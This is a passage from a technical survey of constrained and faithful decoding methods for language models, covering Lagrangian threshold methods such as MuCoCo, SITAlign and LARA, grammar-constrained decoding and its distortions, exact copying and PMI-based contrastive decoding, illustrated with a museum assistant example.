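Suppose one word of the museum's reply has yet to be chosen, and it can be "10" or "9". In this invented example, the model wrongly gives "9" a lower loss, 0.5 against 1.0 for "10". A scorer rates the unfaithfulness of "9" at 0.9 and of "10" at 0.1, and the limit on unfaithfulness is 0.3. The algorithm gives each word a probability of 0.5 instead of choosing one, and uses these probabilities to average the losses.

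In the first round the multiplier is zero, so the loss depends only on the model's preference. The algorithm multiplies each word's probability by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ and rescales, which lowers "10" from 0.50 to 0.38. Average unfaithfulness at the start of the round was 0.5, which is 0.2 over the limit, so with a step size of 2 the multiplier rises by 0.4. In the second round, the loss is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.04 for "10" and 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86 for "9". The loss is still lower for "9", but the gap has narrowed from 0.5 to 0.18.

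| After round | Probability of "10" | Average unfaithfulness | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 2.28 |

The two words have equal losses when the multiplier is 0.625. By round 5 the text meets the limit, but the multiplier is nearly four times 0.625 and falls slowly. It reaches zero in round 12. The model's preference then determines the text, which breaks the limit again in round 24.

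### MuCoCo: adjusting a whole sentence at once

Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, applied this kind of search to whole sentences. Their algorithm, MuCoCo, doesn't write from left to right. It gives every position in the sentence its own probability distribution over the vocabulary, starting with all tokens equally likely. A sentence of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has a million such probabilities. The search adjusts them together with the multipliers, while the language model and the scorers stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

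1. Take the most probable token at each position and compute all the losses for the resulting sentence.
2. Compute the gradient of the Lagrangian, which estimates how the total would change if each token became more probable. Lower the probabilities of tokens that would raise it, raise the others, and rescale each position to sum to one.
3. Raise the multiplier of every broken constraint in proportion to the excess. Lower the other multipliers, but never below zero.
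4. Tighten the thresholds if the schedule calls for it.

Kumar and colleagues add damping to reduce the oscillation seen in the example. In step 2 they replace $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i + d\,(f_i - \epsilon_i)$, where $d$ is a constant that they set to 1. The constraint's weight then adjusts immediately to the size of the violation, instead of changing only as the multiplier gradually rises or falls. In the museum example, the weight in the first round would have been 0.2 instead of zero.

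The schedule in step 4 is meant to stop the search from satisfying the constraints with disfluent text, as it quickly did in early experiments, much as an attacker can fool a classifier with a nonsensical input. For the first 40 rounds, the thresholds are so loose that any text meets them, so the search maximizes only the text's probability under the language model. The schedule then tightens the thresholds steadily until round 80 and holds them there until round 100. The limit on the formality loss, for instance, falls from 10 to 0.69, which raises the required probability of being formal from about 0.00005 to 0.5.

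Since the best length is unknown, the algorithm repeats the search for eleven lengths around that of the greedy output. It then returns the most probable sentence that met every threshold in any of these searches.

### What MuCoCo achieved

Kumar and colleagues first tested MuCoCo by rewriting 1,312 informal sentences formally, using a model built on GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. That model works from a paraphrase of the input and can lose some of the input's meaning, so they added two thresholds on similarity to the original sentence. They compared MuCoCo with greedy decoding and with FUDGE, a method that reweights each next token by a classifier's prediction. In this test, the classifier predicted formality. Separate classifiers then judged whether the outputs were fluent and formal.

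| Method | Constraints | Fluent | Formal | Similarity to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | none | 91% | 78% | 0.69 |
| FUDGE | formality | 90% | 85% | 0.71 |
| MuCoCo | formality | 89% | 93% | 0.67 |
| MuCoCo | two on similarity | 92% | 87% | 0.73 |
| MuCoCo | formality and two on similarity | 93% | 92% | 0.71 |

The formality constraint alone made more sentences formal but moved them further from the original meaning. Adding the similarity thresholds recovered the lost meaning and lowered formality by only one point.

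The second test, translating French subtitles into English, was harder. Kumar and colleagues chose 1,360 sentences for which beam search gave informal translations. With constraints on formality and on similarity to the French, a separate classifier rated 23% of MuCoCo's translations as formal, compared with 6% for FUDGE. The score for overlap with reference translations fell from 42.1 to 39.8. The constraint required a formality probability of at least 0.5 for every sentence, so either the search often failed to meet it or the two classifiers disagreed. Two annotators also compared 100 of these translations with those from beam search for both formality and faithfulness to the French. They agreed on 79 pairs, favouring MuCoCo in 37%, beam search in 18% and both equally in 21%.

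Tighter thresholds can damage the text because the primary objective has no minimum. One input compares the writer's ex to King Kong. With the formality threshold at 0.5, the ex looks "similar to King Kong" in the output. At 0.9, the ex "possesses the qualities of King Kong approximately". Tightening the similarity threshold as well made the sentence ungrammatical.

Kumar and colleagues mention polite dialogue as a possible use, but they didn't test MuCoCo on dialogue or on faithfulness to a source document. Their similarity scores measure faithfulness poorly, since changing "10" to "9" may barely affect the similarity of two sentences. A suitable faithfulness scorer would have to supply gradients and share the language model's vocabulary. The search is also slow. It took about 90 minutes for 1,200 sentences on one graphics card, while beam search took two to five minutes.

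*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the idea to diffusion language models, which fill in a sentence over several passes. Its method adjusts token probabilities with multipliers that it updates during generation, and it needs neither retraining nor an auxiliary model. But the constraint has to break down into a score for each token, which suits a list of banned words better than a judgement about whether a source supports a sentence. The diffusion models in the experiments also never revise a token after placing it, so the method has to enforce the constraint strongly enough in the early passes.

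### Satisficing alignment: a new multiplier for each token

Other methods keep ordinary generation and use multipliers to adjust it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign. It is based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means settling for options that are good enough instead of looking for the best.

Let $Q_i(z)$ be the score that the finished reply can expect on criterion $i$ if the next token is $z$. At each position, SITAlign looks for the next-token distribution $\pi$ that solves

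$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[Q_1(z)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[Q_i(z)] \ge \tau_i$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's distribution. The solution has a familiar form:

$$\pi(z) \;\propto\; \pi_0(z)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(Q_1(z) + \textstyle\sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i Q_i(z)\big)\Big)$$

Decoding with minimum levels resembles decoding with weights, but the multipliers change from token to token. If the expected harmlessness of the reply is above its threshold, the multiplier for harmlessness is zero and only helpfulness affects the choice of token. If it is below the threshold, the multiplier becomes positive.

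Solving for the exact multipliers at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a formula. With one threshold, the multiplier is roughly the shortfall divided by the rate at which raising the multiplier would close it. SITAlign also estimates $Q_i$ by generating continuations for each of ten candidate tokens and scoring them with reward models. The paper's theorems bound how far these approximations can move the Lagrangian from its best value. Since the Lagrangian adds the primary reward to the weighted violations, this bound doesn't guarantee that any one threshold is met.

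The experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, the product of tuned models, using GPT-4 to judge replies from 7-billion-parameter models. With helpfulness as the primary objective and a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's rate of winning or tying on helpfulness exceeded MOD's by 22.3%. With a threshold on humour instead, the margin was about 10%. A third test maximised the quality of summaries subject to a threshold on faithfulness, and SITAlign again did better on quality. This test is the closest to faithful dialogue, but its task was summarising posts.

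MOD scored higher than SITAlign on the criteria that had thresholds, including harmlessness and faithfulness. The two methods therefore made different trade-offs, and SITAlign's lead on the primary objective doesn't establish that its trade-offs are better. Comparing the methods' helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness would be more informative. The thresholds were also modest, since the researchers set them so that SITAlign's replies won or tied against the baseline model's in half of the comparisons. Higher thresholds made the replies less helpful and, beyond a certain point, did little to improve the constrained criterion.

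### LARA: one multiplier, calibrated in advance

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The system generates $N$ complete replies to a prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. It never has to score an unfinished reply or change a token's probability, but it can only choose among replies the model produces.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to build a threshold into that score. Their method, LARA, uses a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harm. It maximises expected reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, while keeping the expected cost at or below $\tau$. The expectation covers all prompts and all replies, so there is a single multiplier $\lambda$ for the whole system. For any given $\lambda$, the best distribution over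 replies is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}$$

As $\lambda$ rises, the expected cost under this distribution falls or stays the same, so we can easily find the right value by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely replies, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. At $\lambda = 0$, the first reply has a probability of 0.73 and the expected cost is 0.46, which is too high. At $\lambda = 1$, the probabilities swap and the expected cost is −0.46, lower than necessary. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the replies are equally likely and the expected cost is zero.

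Chittepu and colleagues did this with 2,000 calibration prompts and 20 replies to each. In case the calibration set differed from real use, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and took a value near the top of the range they found. The system then generates 20 replies to each new prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

They tested several thresholds on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters.

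| Highest average cost allowed | Multiplier | Average cost measured |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | not feasible |

With the threshold at −3.00, choosing the most helpful reply already meets it, so the multiplier is zero. At −4.50 the multiplier exceeds 17, and helpfulness has almost no effect on which reply is selected. An operator can take this steep rise as a sign that the threshold is close to the limit of what the model can do.

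These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying theory. The derivation assumes that the system samples replies according to $\pi_\lambda$, but best-of-20 always returns the highest-scoring one. Chittepu and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated multiplier, but the bound is very loose. For example, if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 1, then with 20 replies per prompt one term of the bound on the error in expected cost is about 345, although costs in that range can't differ by more than 2.

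The constraint also holds only on average. If nineteen replies each have a cost of −5 and the twentieth has a cost of 15, the average is −4 and the system still meets its threshold. Likewise, many accurate replies can offset one invented opening time in an average faithfulness score. InferenceGuard, described in the section on written policies, aims to provide a guarantee for individual replies.

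On 1,024 test prompts scored by reward and cost models, best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model for safety, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, another fine-tuning method, had the best balance overall.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same replies, its ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflect a single judgment of overall quality. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether users would notice the difference the multiplier makes.

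The score $r - \lambda c$ can also guide decoding token by token, but Chittepu and colleagues call this use a heuristic. The multiplier is right for complete replies, but getting the matching probability for the next token would require averaging over every way of finishing the reply, which is infeasible. The token-level methods they tested approximate this average in different ways. As measured by the scoring models, all of them were less helpful but more harmless than the unguided model.

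### When no reply meets every threshold

Sometimes the thresholds conflict. If a visitor asks where the museum's staff come in, no reply can both answer the question and follow the rule against discussing staff access. Kumar and colleagues avoided a similar conflict by not using MuCoCo to turn one-star reviews into five-star ones, since the result could not keep the meaning of the original. At other times a suitable reply exists, but the search does not find it.

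When MuCoCo finds no sentence that meets every threshold, it returns the one with the best primary score, however badly it breaks the constraints. In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues kept the candidate that met the most constraints within each search, but chose between candidates of different lengths by the primary score alone. SITAlign's approximate formula gives a finite multiplier even for a threshold that no distribution could meet, so generation continues. LARA can detect during calibration that a threshold cannot be met on average, but if all 20 replies to a particular prompt are harmful, it still returns one of them.

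None of these methods therefore turns a threshold into a hard constraint. To do that, an operator would have to check the chosen reply and provide a fallback, such as telling the visitor that the assistant can't help with that question. The fallback must be exempt from the relevance threshold, or it would fail too. Alternatively, the operator could decide in advance which thresholds to relax first. The museum could start with fluency, because a clumsy sentence is a smaller problem than a wrong opening time.

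### Who chooses the levels

The researchers in all three projects set the thresholds themselves, each in a different way. Kumar and colleagues used a probability of 0.5 for formality because that is where a classifier's predicted label changes, and based the similarity thresholds on averages over a development set. They warn that most such classifiers are poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the classifier is right nine times out of ten.

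The SITAlign researchers grouped replies by harmlessness score, on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the replies scoring above −12 to be harmless. This gives a threshold of −12 a concrete meaning, although it depends on GPT-4's judgement and still allows up to one reply in ten that GPT-4 would call harmful. Chittepu and colleagues set the maximum average cost at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because the Qwen model's costs started higher. Their thresholds reflect what each model could achieve rather than how much harm a user should have to accept.

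The museum could adapt the SITAlign procedure by having people label a sample of real replies as supported or unsupported by the source. It would then set the threshold at the lowest score above which the share of unsupported replies is acceptable. The museum would still have to decide what share is acceptable, and repeat the labeling and threshold setting whenever it changed the scorer or its visitors asked a different kind of question.

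## Grammars that allow only supported statements

The threshold methods can all return a reply that breaks a constraint. If a system can describe every permitted reply in advance, it can make breaking the constraint impossible. The usual way to write such a description is a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with words or with other placeholders. A small one for the museum's Sunday opening time might have two rules:

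- REPLY → "The museum opens at HOUR on Sunday." or "On Sunday, it opens at HOUR."
- HOUR → "10" or "10 o'clock"

These rules produce four replies, all of which the notice supports. Larger grammars can cover far more replies than anyone could list, because rules combine and a rule can refer to itself. Grammars can also encode rules of conduct, which the section on written policies covers.

### Checking each token

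During generation, the system runs a parser, a program that checks text against the grammar. After each token, the parser works out which tokens could come next without making a legal reply impossible. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) gives the standard definition of this set. In the notation used here, it is

$$A(y_{<t}) = \{v : y_{<t}\,v\,z \text{ is a legal reply for some continuation } z\}$$

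The system then masks every other token (sets its probability to zero) and rescales the remaining probabilities. After "The museum opens at", only "10" is allowed. The token that ends a reply is allowed only when the reply is complete, so the system can't stop at "The museum opens at". The reply therefore always fits the grammar, unless generation hits a length limit first.

### Turning a calendar query into a grammar

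The museum's grammar contains one fact, written in by hand. A working assistant needs different facts for every question, so *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) builds a new grammar for every reply. Its method, dataflow transduction, is for assistants that answer by running a small program, as in the SMCalFlow conversations.

Suppose a user asks, "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", and the calendar has one, a product review from 2:00 to 3:00. The system produces its reply in four steps:

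1. A separate component translates the question into a program that looks up tomorrow's events and checks whether there are any. The system runs the program and represents it as a dataflow graph, in which each node is an operation or a value, together with its result.
2. Hand-written rules look for patterns in the graph. Each rule has a template and some code that decides whether the rule applies. One rule applies to a search for events on a given date, and its template is "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]." Its code also computes the values that the template needs, here the number of events and the first event.
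3. Each slot in the template points to one node of the graph, and further rules supply ways to describe that node. The date might become "tomorrow" or "on Tuesday", and the event might appear by name, by time or both. Together, the rules form a grammar of all the permitted replies to this question.
4. The language model writes the reply by beam search, keeping the five most probable partial replies that the parser can still complete.

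The pointers in step 3 restrict the start-time slot to the start time of that meeting, so the reply can't contain the intrinsic error that the review starts at 3:00.

The rules can leave some grammatical choices to the language model. For example, one template allows both "is" and "are", and both "organizer" and "organizers", and the model picks the combination that fits. It would take many more rules to guarantee grammatical sentences without the model's help.

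Rules can also require a reply to include certain details. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant mishears a name and books a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. A brief confirmation would be faithful to what the assistant did, but the user might not notice the mistake. If the rules require every reply to repeat the name, the user can notice the mistake and correct it. The grammar alone doesn't prevent such mistakes, because it guarantees only that the reply matches the program, even when the program misrepresents what the user wanted.

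### What the experiments found

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, on SMCalFlow's calendar queries. They compared ordinary beam search with beam search constrained by the grammar, and also tested random strings from the grammar and the dataset's reference replies. Three crowdworkers judged each reply to 297 queries, and the table gives the percentage that passed by majority vote.

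| Replies | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model, unconstrained | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model inside the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The random strings are as truthful as the reference replies but often ungrammatical. The unconstrained model produces well-written replies but gets facts wrong, even though its prompt contained the correct result. Combining the two produces replies that are both truthful and well written. The gain in relevance is ten replies, too few to be significant at the strict level the researchers used.

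The constrained replies are more reliable than their truthfulness scores suggest. Fang and colleagues inspected the 23 reference replies that failed on truthfulness and attributed nine to questionable data, eight to mistakes by the crowdworkers and six to tied votes. A score of about 92% was therefore close to the highest possible in this evaluation. When they checked 100 replies from each system themselves, they found 19 untruths from the unconstrained model and none from the constrained one.

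The constrained model made 11 omissions, and the unconstrained model made 3. In one example, a user asked for any events during the previous March. The reference reply names an event, "Dancing in Athenny", and gives its date and time. The constrained model omitted these details and answered, "Looks like it", while the unconstrained model invented a different event.

In seven of the 11 omissions, the unconstrained model's reply had contained a false statement. This suggests that omissions can occur when the model assigns most of its probability to the wrong event. Every extra token lowers a reply's total probability, so a reply that names the right event can then score lower than a short reply that names none. Fang and colleagues suggest penalising short replies or giving the grammar's rules different weights. A designer could also delete the rule that permits "Looks like it", at least for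 questions that ask for details.

The test favoured the grammar. The researchers wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours and could look at the validation examples while writing them. The 8,938 training and 1,041 validation examples include only those whose reference replies the rules can produce. These replies came from an earlier system that also used rules, although human experts had checked them. The results therefore show how well the method works once suitable rules exist, but provide little evidence of how it handles requests that the rule writers did not anticipate.

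In a further test, Fang and colleagues removed the program's result from the prompt. The unconstrained model's rate of exactly matching the reference reply fell from 47% to 27%, while the constrained model's rate fell only from 56% to 54%, because its grammar still had access to the result. The constrained model still needed fine-tuning, without which it matched the reference only 2% of the time. Current models are far larger than CodeT5-base and probably copy times and names more reliably, so the grammar may improve their truthfulness less.

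Fourteen rules were enough for the MultiWOZ conversations. Two of the researchers rated 100 constrained replies and 100 replies from MTTOD, a neural system without a grammar. They judged all 100 constrained replies truthful, compared with 89 of MTTOD's. Seven of MTTOD's 11 errors came from writing replies with placeholders and filling in the real values afterwards, and the other four were hallucinations. The raters checked the replies against the action MTTOD had selected, so a reply that accurately described a wrong action counted as truthful.

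### How masking changes the choice of reply

Masking guarantees a legal reply but can make an unsuitable one much more likely. Suppose a visitor asks, "Can you tell me when the museum opens on Sunday?", and the grammar permits only "Yes." and "The museum opens at 10 on Sunday." Suppose the model starts with "Yes" 90% of the time and with "The" 10% of the time. After "Yes", it ends the reply only 1% of the time and nearly always continues with a comma, on the way to "Yes, we open at 10", which the grammar doesn't include. After "The", it always writes the legal sentence.

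Both openings are legal, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. If the system draws "Yes", the mask removes the comma and forces a full stop, so the visitor gets "Yes." 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model would write "Yes." in 0.9% of its replies and the full sentence in 10%, so "Yes." would make up only 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, of its legal replies.

To reproduce that share, the system has to take account of how each opening is likely to end. Let $h(y_{<t})$ be the probability that the unconstrained model would turn the partial reply $y_{<t}$ into a legal one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the correct next-token probability from Bayes' rule:

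$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, \text{legal}) = P(v \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{h(y_{<t}v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.01 after "Yes", 1 after "The" and 0.109 at the start, so the formula gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109 = 0.083. Masking in effect treats $h$ as 1 for every partial reply that has any legal ending, however improbable. Computing $h$ exactly is infeasible for a language model because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings.

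Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, Mixtral-8x7B produced one about 90% of the time. This fell to 30% under a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, because the model often started with 0 and the grammar then forced the rest of the string to be zeros. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting several tokens and then checking them.

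When every legal reply is supported by the source, this distortion makes replies less relevant or less natural, but not less faithful. The result also depends on the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding would always answer "Yes." in the example. Beam search with two partial replies would keep both openings and then choose the full sentence, because its total probability under the original model is 0.1, compared with 0.009 for "Yes." But a longer reply has many more possible openings, and beam search can discard a good one before its advantage shows.

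### Correcting the distortion

Rejection sampling removes the distortion completely. The system generates replies without a mask and discards them until one fits the grammar. In the museum example, this takes about nine attempts on average, but it can take far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B generated 500 test files for a database program, and only 2 fitted the grammar.

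Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates $h$ from earlier samples. It starts by assuming, as masking does, that $h$ is 1 for every partial reply with a legal ending. After each sample, it works backwards through the tokens and lowers the estimates by the probability that the mask removed. If the first sample is "Yes.", ASAp records that 99% of the probability after "Yes" was illegal and lowers the estimate there to 0.01. "Yes" then has a probability of 8% in the next sample. The estimates never fall below the true values and approach them as the number of samples grows.

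*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this can be very slow when the model has many ways of breaking the grammar, since ASAp has to discover each one. Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B, mainly on writing short programs, and drew 2,000 samples per problem. ASAp moved towards the correct distribution on most problems but barely improved on some. It produced correct programs 38% more often than masking for one kind of problem and 73% less often for another. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's preferences among the legal outputs, and those preferences can be wrong.

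Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that improve a sample by repeated random changes. Their algorithm starts with a masked reply. In each round it picks a position, rewrites everything after that position with the mask on, and decides whether to keep the new version. If $w$ is the current reply, $w'$ the new one and $q(w' \mid w)$ the probability of proposing $w'$ from $w$, the probability of accepting is

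$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(w')\, q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\, q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

In the simplest version, the algorithm rewrites the whole reply each round. In the museum example, it always accepts a change from "Yes." to the full sentence, and accepts the reverse change only once in a hundred proposals. The probability of "Yes." falls from 90% to 34% after ten rounds and 16% after twenty. Every intermediate reply is legal, so the system can stop whenever it runs out of time. The drawback is that each round generates new text.

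A third approach learns the correction in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SHIM, which trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labelled as legal or not. The model uses a candidate token and the parser's current state to predict whether the finished output will be legal. During generation, SHIM multiplies each legal token's probability by this prediction, which estimates $h$.

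They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for short logical expressions. The table shows the average KL divergence from the correct distribution, calculated from their results for each grammar, and the average time per output.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

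SHIM was faster than masking alone, probably because it avoided openings that force long endings. The results were less clear on four database queries, since masking alone was closest to the correct distribution on one of them.

None of these experiments involved dialogue, and the learned corrections would be hard to use with dataflow transduction because it builds a new grammar for every turn. ASAp's estimates from one turn wouldn't apply to the next, and its first sample is no better than masking. SHIM would need another 1,000 outputs for each new grammar. The Markov chain method needs no preparation, so it looks better suited to dialogue, provided the user can wait for several rounds of sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs, but this changes the model.

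Masking also relies on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and tokens that are each legal can form an illegal sequence. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number: "1." and ".1" are both valid, but choosing each character independently can produce "..". Their algorithm samples a complete legal sequence in each pass. It works for constraints written as finite automata, which can't express the unlimited nesting that a context-free grammar allows. On one function-calling test, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding.

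### Exact quotation

It is impractical to write a grammar that covers every statement a prose source supports, but a program can still check whether a quotation is exact. Models often make mistakes when copying, such as replacing a token in the middle of a passage or continuing past its end. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters reproduced the requested text perfectly in 51.9% of cases.

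A simple mask that kept the output consistent with the source didn't help. It averaged 51.6% because it couldn't reliably locate the start or end of the requested passage. It failed on every contract because the clauses had to appear inside a structured data format that the source did not contain.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CopyGen, leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trained networks that control three decisions:

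1. **When to copy.** CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the run is long enough, a network decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** Another network proposes a number of tokens to take from the source.
3. **When to stop.** The main model scores the proposed tokens in turn. CopyGen subtracts the score of the strongest alternative from the score of the source token, then adds a learned correction. It outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected difference is not above zero.

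Suppose the assistant is quoting "visitors under 18 enter free" and the main model scores "free" at 7.9 and "freely" at 8.0. The difference is −0.1, so ordinary decoding would choose "freely" and misquote the passage. A correction of 0.3 makes the difference positive and keeps "free". Near the end of a passage, a negative correction can stop the copying.

The table shows the percentage of exact copies, averaged over the three models, with and without fine-tuning on the task.

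| Source | Original models | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Program code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random character strings | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |

CopyGen helps most when fine-tuning isn't possible. After fine-tuning, it adds less than one point on each of the three realistic tasks, and nearly all of the remaining gain comes from random strings. CopyGen also makes generation more than ten times faster, because it can output many tokens at once. But it doesn't guarantee exact copying, as the results for contracts show.

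An exact quotation can also mislead. The words "enter free" appear in the museum's notice, but a reply that says visitors "enter free" without mentioning the age limit is unfaithful.

### Why open-ended conversation resists a grammar

Calendar replies suit a grammar because they combine a few kinds of fields in predictable ways. A rule writer would have to anticipate much more in a conversation about a prose source. Li and colleagues classify dialogue as open-ended, meaning that the same input can have many acceptable outputs with different meanings. If a visitor says that her son loves dinosaurs, the assistant could recommend a gallery, ask how old he is or mention that children enter free. If the grammar leaves out one of these replies, the assistant can't give it, even when it would fit well. Li and colleagues also say that systems built on templates and rules are usually faithful but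 tend to lack fluency and informativeness. Adding a language model makes the wording more fluent, but it can't supply information that the rules leave out.

A prose passage also supports statements that don't appear in it. If the passage gives a museum's opening time as 10, the assistant may tell a visitor that she can't get in at 9. A grammar can't determine whether the passage supports such a statement, because that depends on what both mean, and a grammar checks only the form of the words. The parser also has to accept or reject each token before the statement is complete.

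The designer could restrict only names, numbers and dates to those in the source and leave the other words free. But this would permit "The museum never opens at 10 on Sunday", whose number and day both come from the notice. Dataflow transduction avoids this problem because its rules control every word of the reply.

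## Comparing the model's predictions with and without the source

A system can measure how much a page of prose affects the model's choice of words, even though a grammar can't cover a conversation about that page. It runs the model twice at every step, once with the source in the input and once without it, and compares the next-token probabilities. A token that becomes much more likely with the source probably comes from the source. If the probability barely changes, the model would have written the token anyway, from its training or from the conversation. Contrastive decoding uses this difference to choose tokens.

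### Rewarding what the source makes more likely

Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, built such a method for dialogue. They measure the effect of the source by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of a reply $y$ given the source $d$ and the conversation $h$ with its probability given the conversation alone:

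$$\mathrm{PMI}(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid d, h)}{P(y \mid h)}$$

Both probabilities are products over the tokens of the reply, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per token. The decoding method, PMI-Decode, can therefore score each candidate token without waiting for the finished reply. Let $P_s(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ with the source and $P_0(v)$ its probability without the source. PMI-Decode looks for the token with the highest value of

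$$(1-\alpha)\log P_s(v) + \alpha \log \frac{P_s(v)}{P_0(v)} \;=\; \log P_s(v) - \alpha \log P_0(v)$$

This is a weighted sum of two criteria, likelihood and the influence of the source, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shows that the method is ordinary decoding at $\alpha = 0$, and that a higher $\alpha$ penalises tokens more heavily for being likely without the source.

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's assistant how old her son can be and still get in free. The notice gives the limit as under 18, but the model's training data includes many museums with lower limits. The reply so far is "Visitors under", and these are four of the candidates for the next token, with invented probabilities.

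| Next token | With the notice | Without the notice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 12 |
| Mill | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks "12", which is wrong. The correct answer, "18", scores higher once $\alpha$ exceeds $\log(0.40/0.30) / \log(0.50/0.05)$, or about 0.125, so a small weight on the contrast corrects the reply.

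A large weight can also select an ungrammatical token. At $\alpha = 1$, only the ratio counts, and the highest-scoring token is "Mill", from the street name in the notice. Its probability after "Visitors under" is almost zero, but it is a hundred times lower without the notice. Nandwani and colleagues found that tokens from the document could break the grammar like this, so they first restricted the candidates to the top-p set, using the probabilities with the source. With $p = 0.6$, only "12" and "18" remain, and "18" wins at every $\alpha$ above 0.125.

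With $p = 0.75$, the set also includes "8", which scores highest when $\alpha$ is above 0.70. The notice makes "8" more likely because it lists 8 as the opening time of the staff entrance, which is unrelated to the age limit. PMI measures how much the source influences a token, not whether the source supports the resulting statement, so contrast can itself introduce an intrinsic error.

### Faithfulness gained, grammar lost

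Nandwani and colleagues fine-tuned BART-Large, a model from 2019, separately on MultiDoc2Dial, TopicalChat and FaithDial. Under beam search on FaithDial, PMI-Decode raised the Q2 score from 0.83 to 0.87. Q2 is an automatic measure of faithfulness that turns the reply into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference reply, fell from 13.53 to 12.38. Q2 also rose and BLEU also fell under beam search on the other two datasets.

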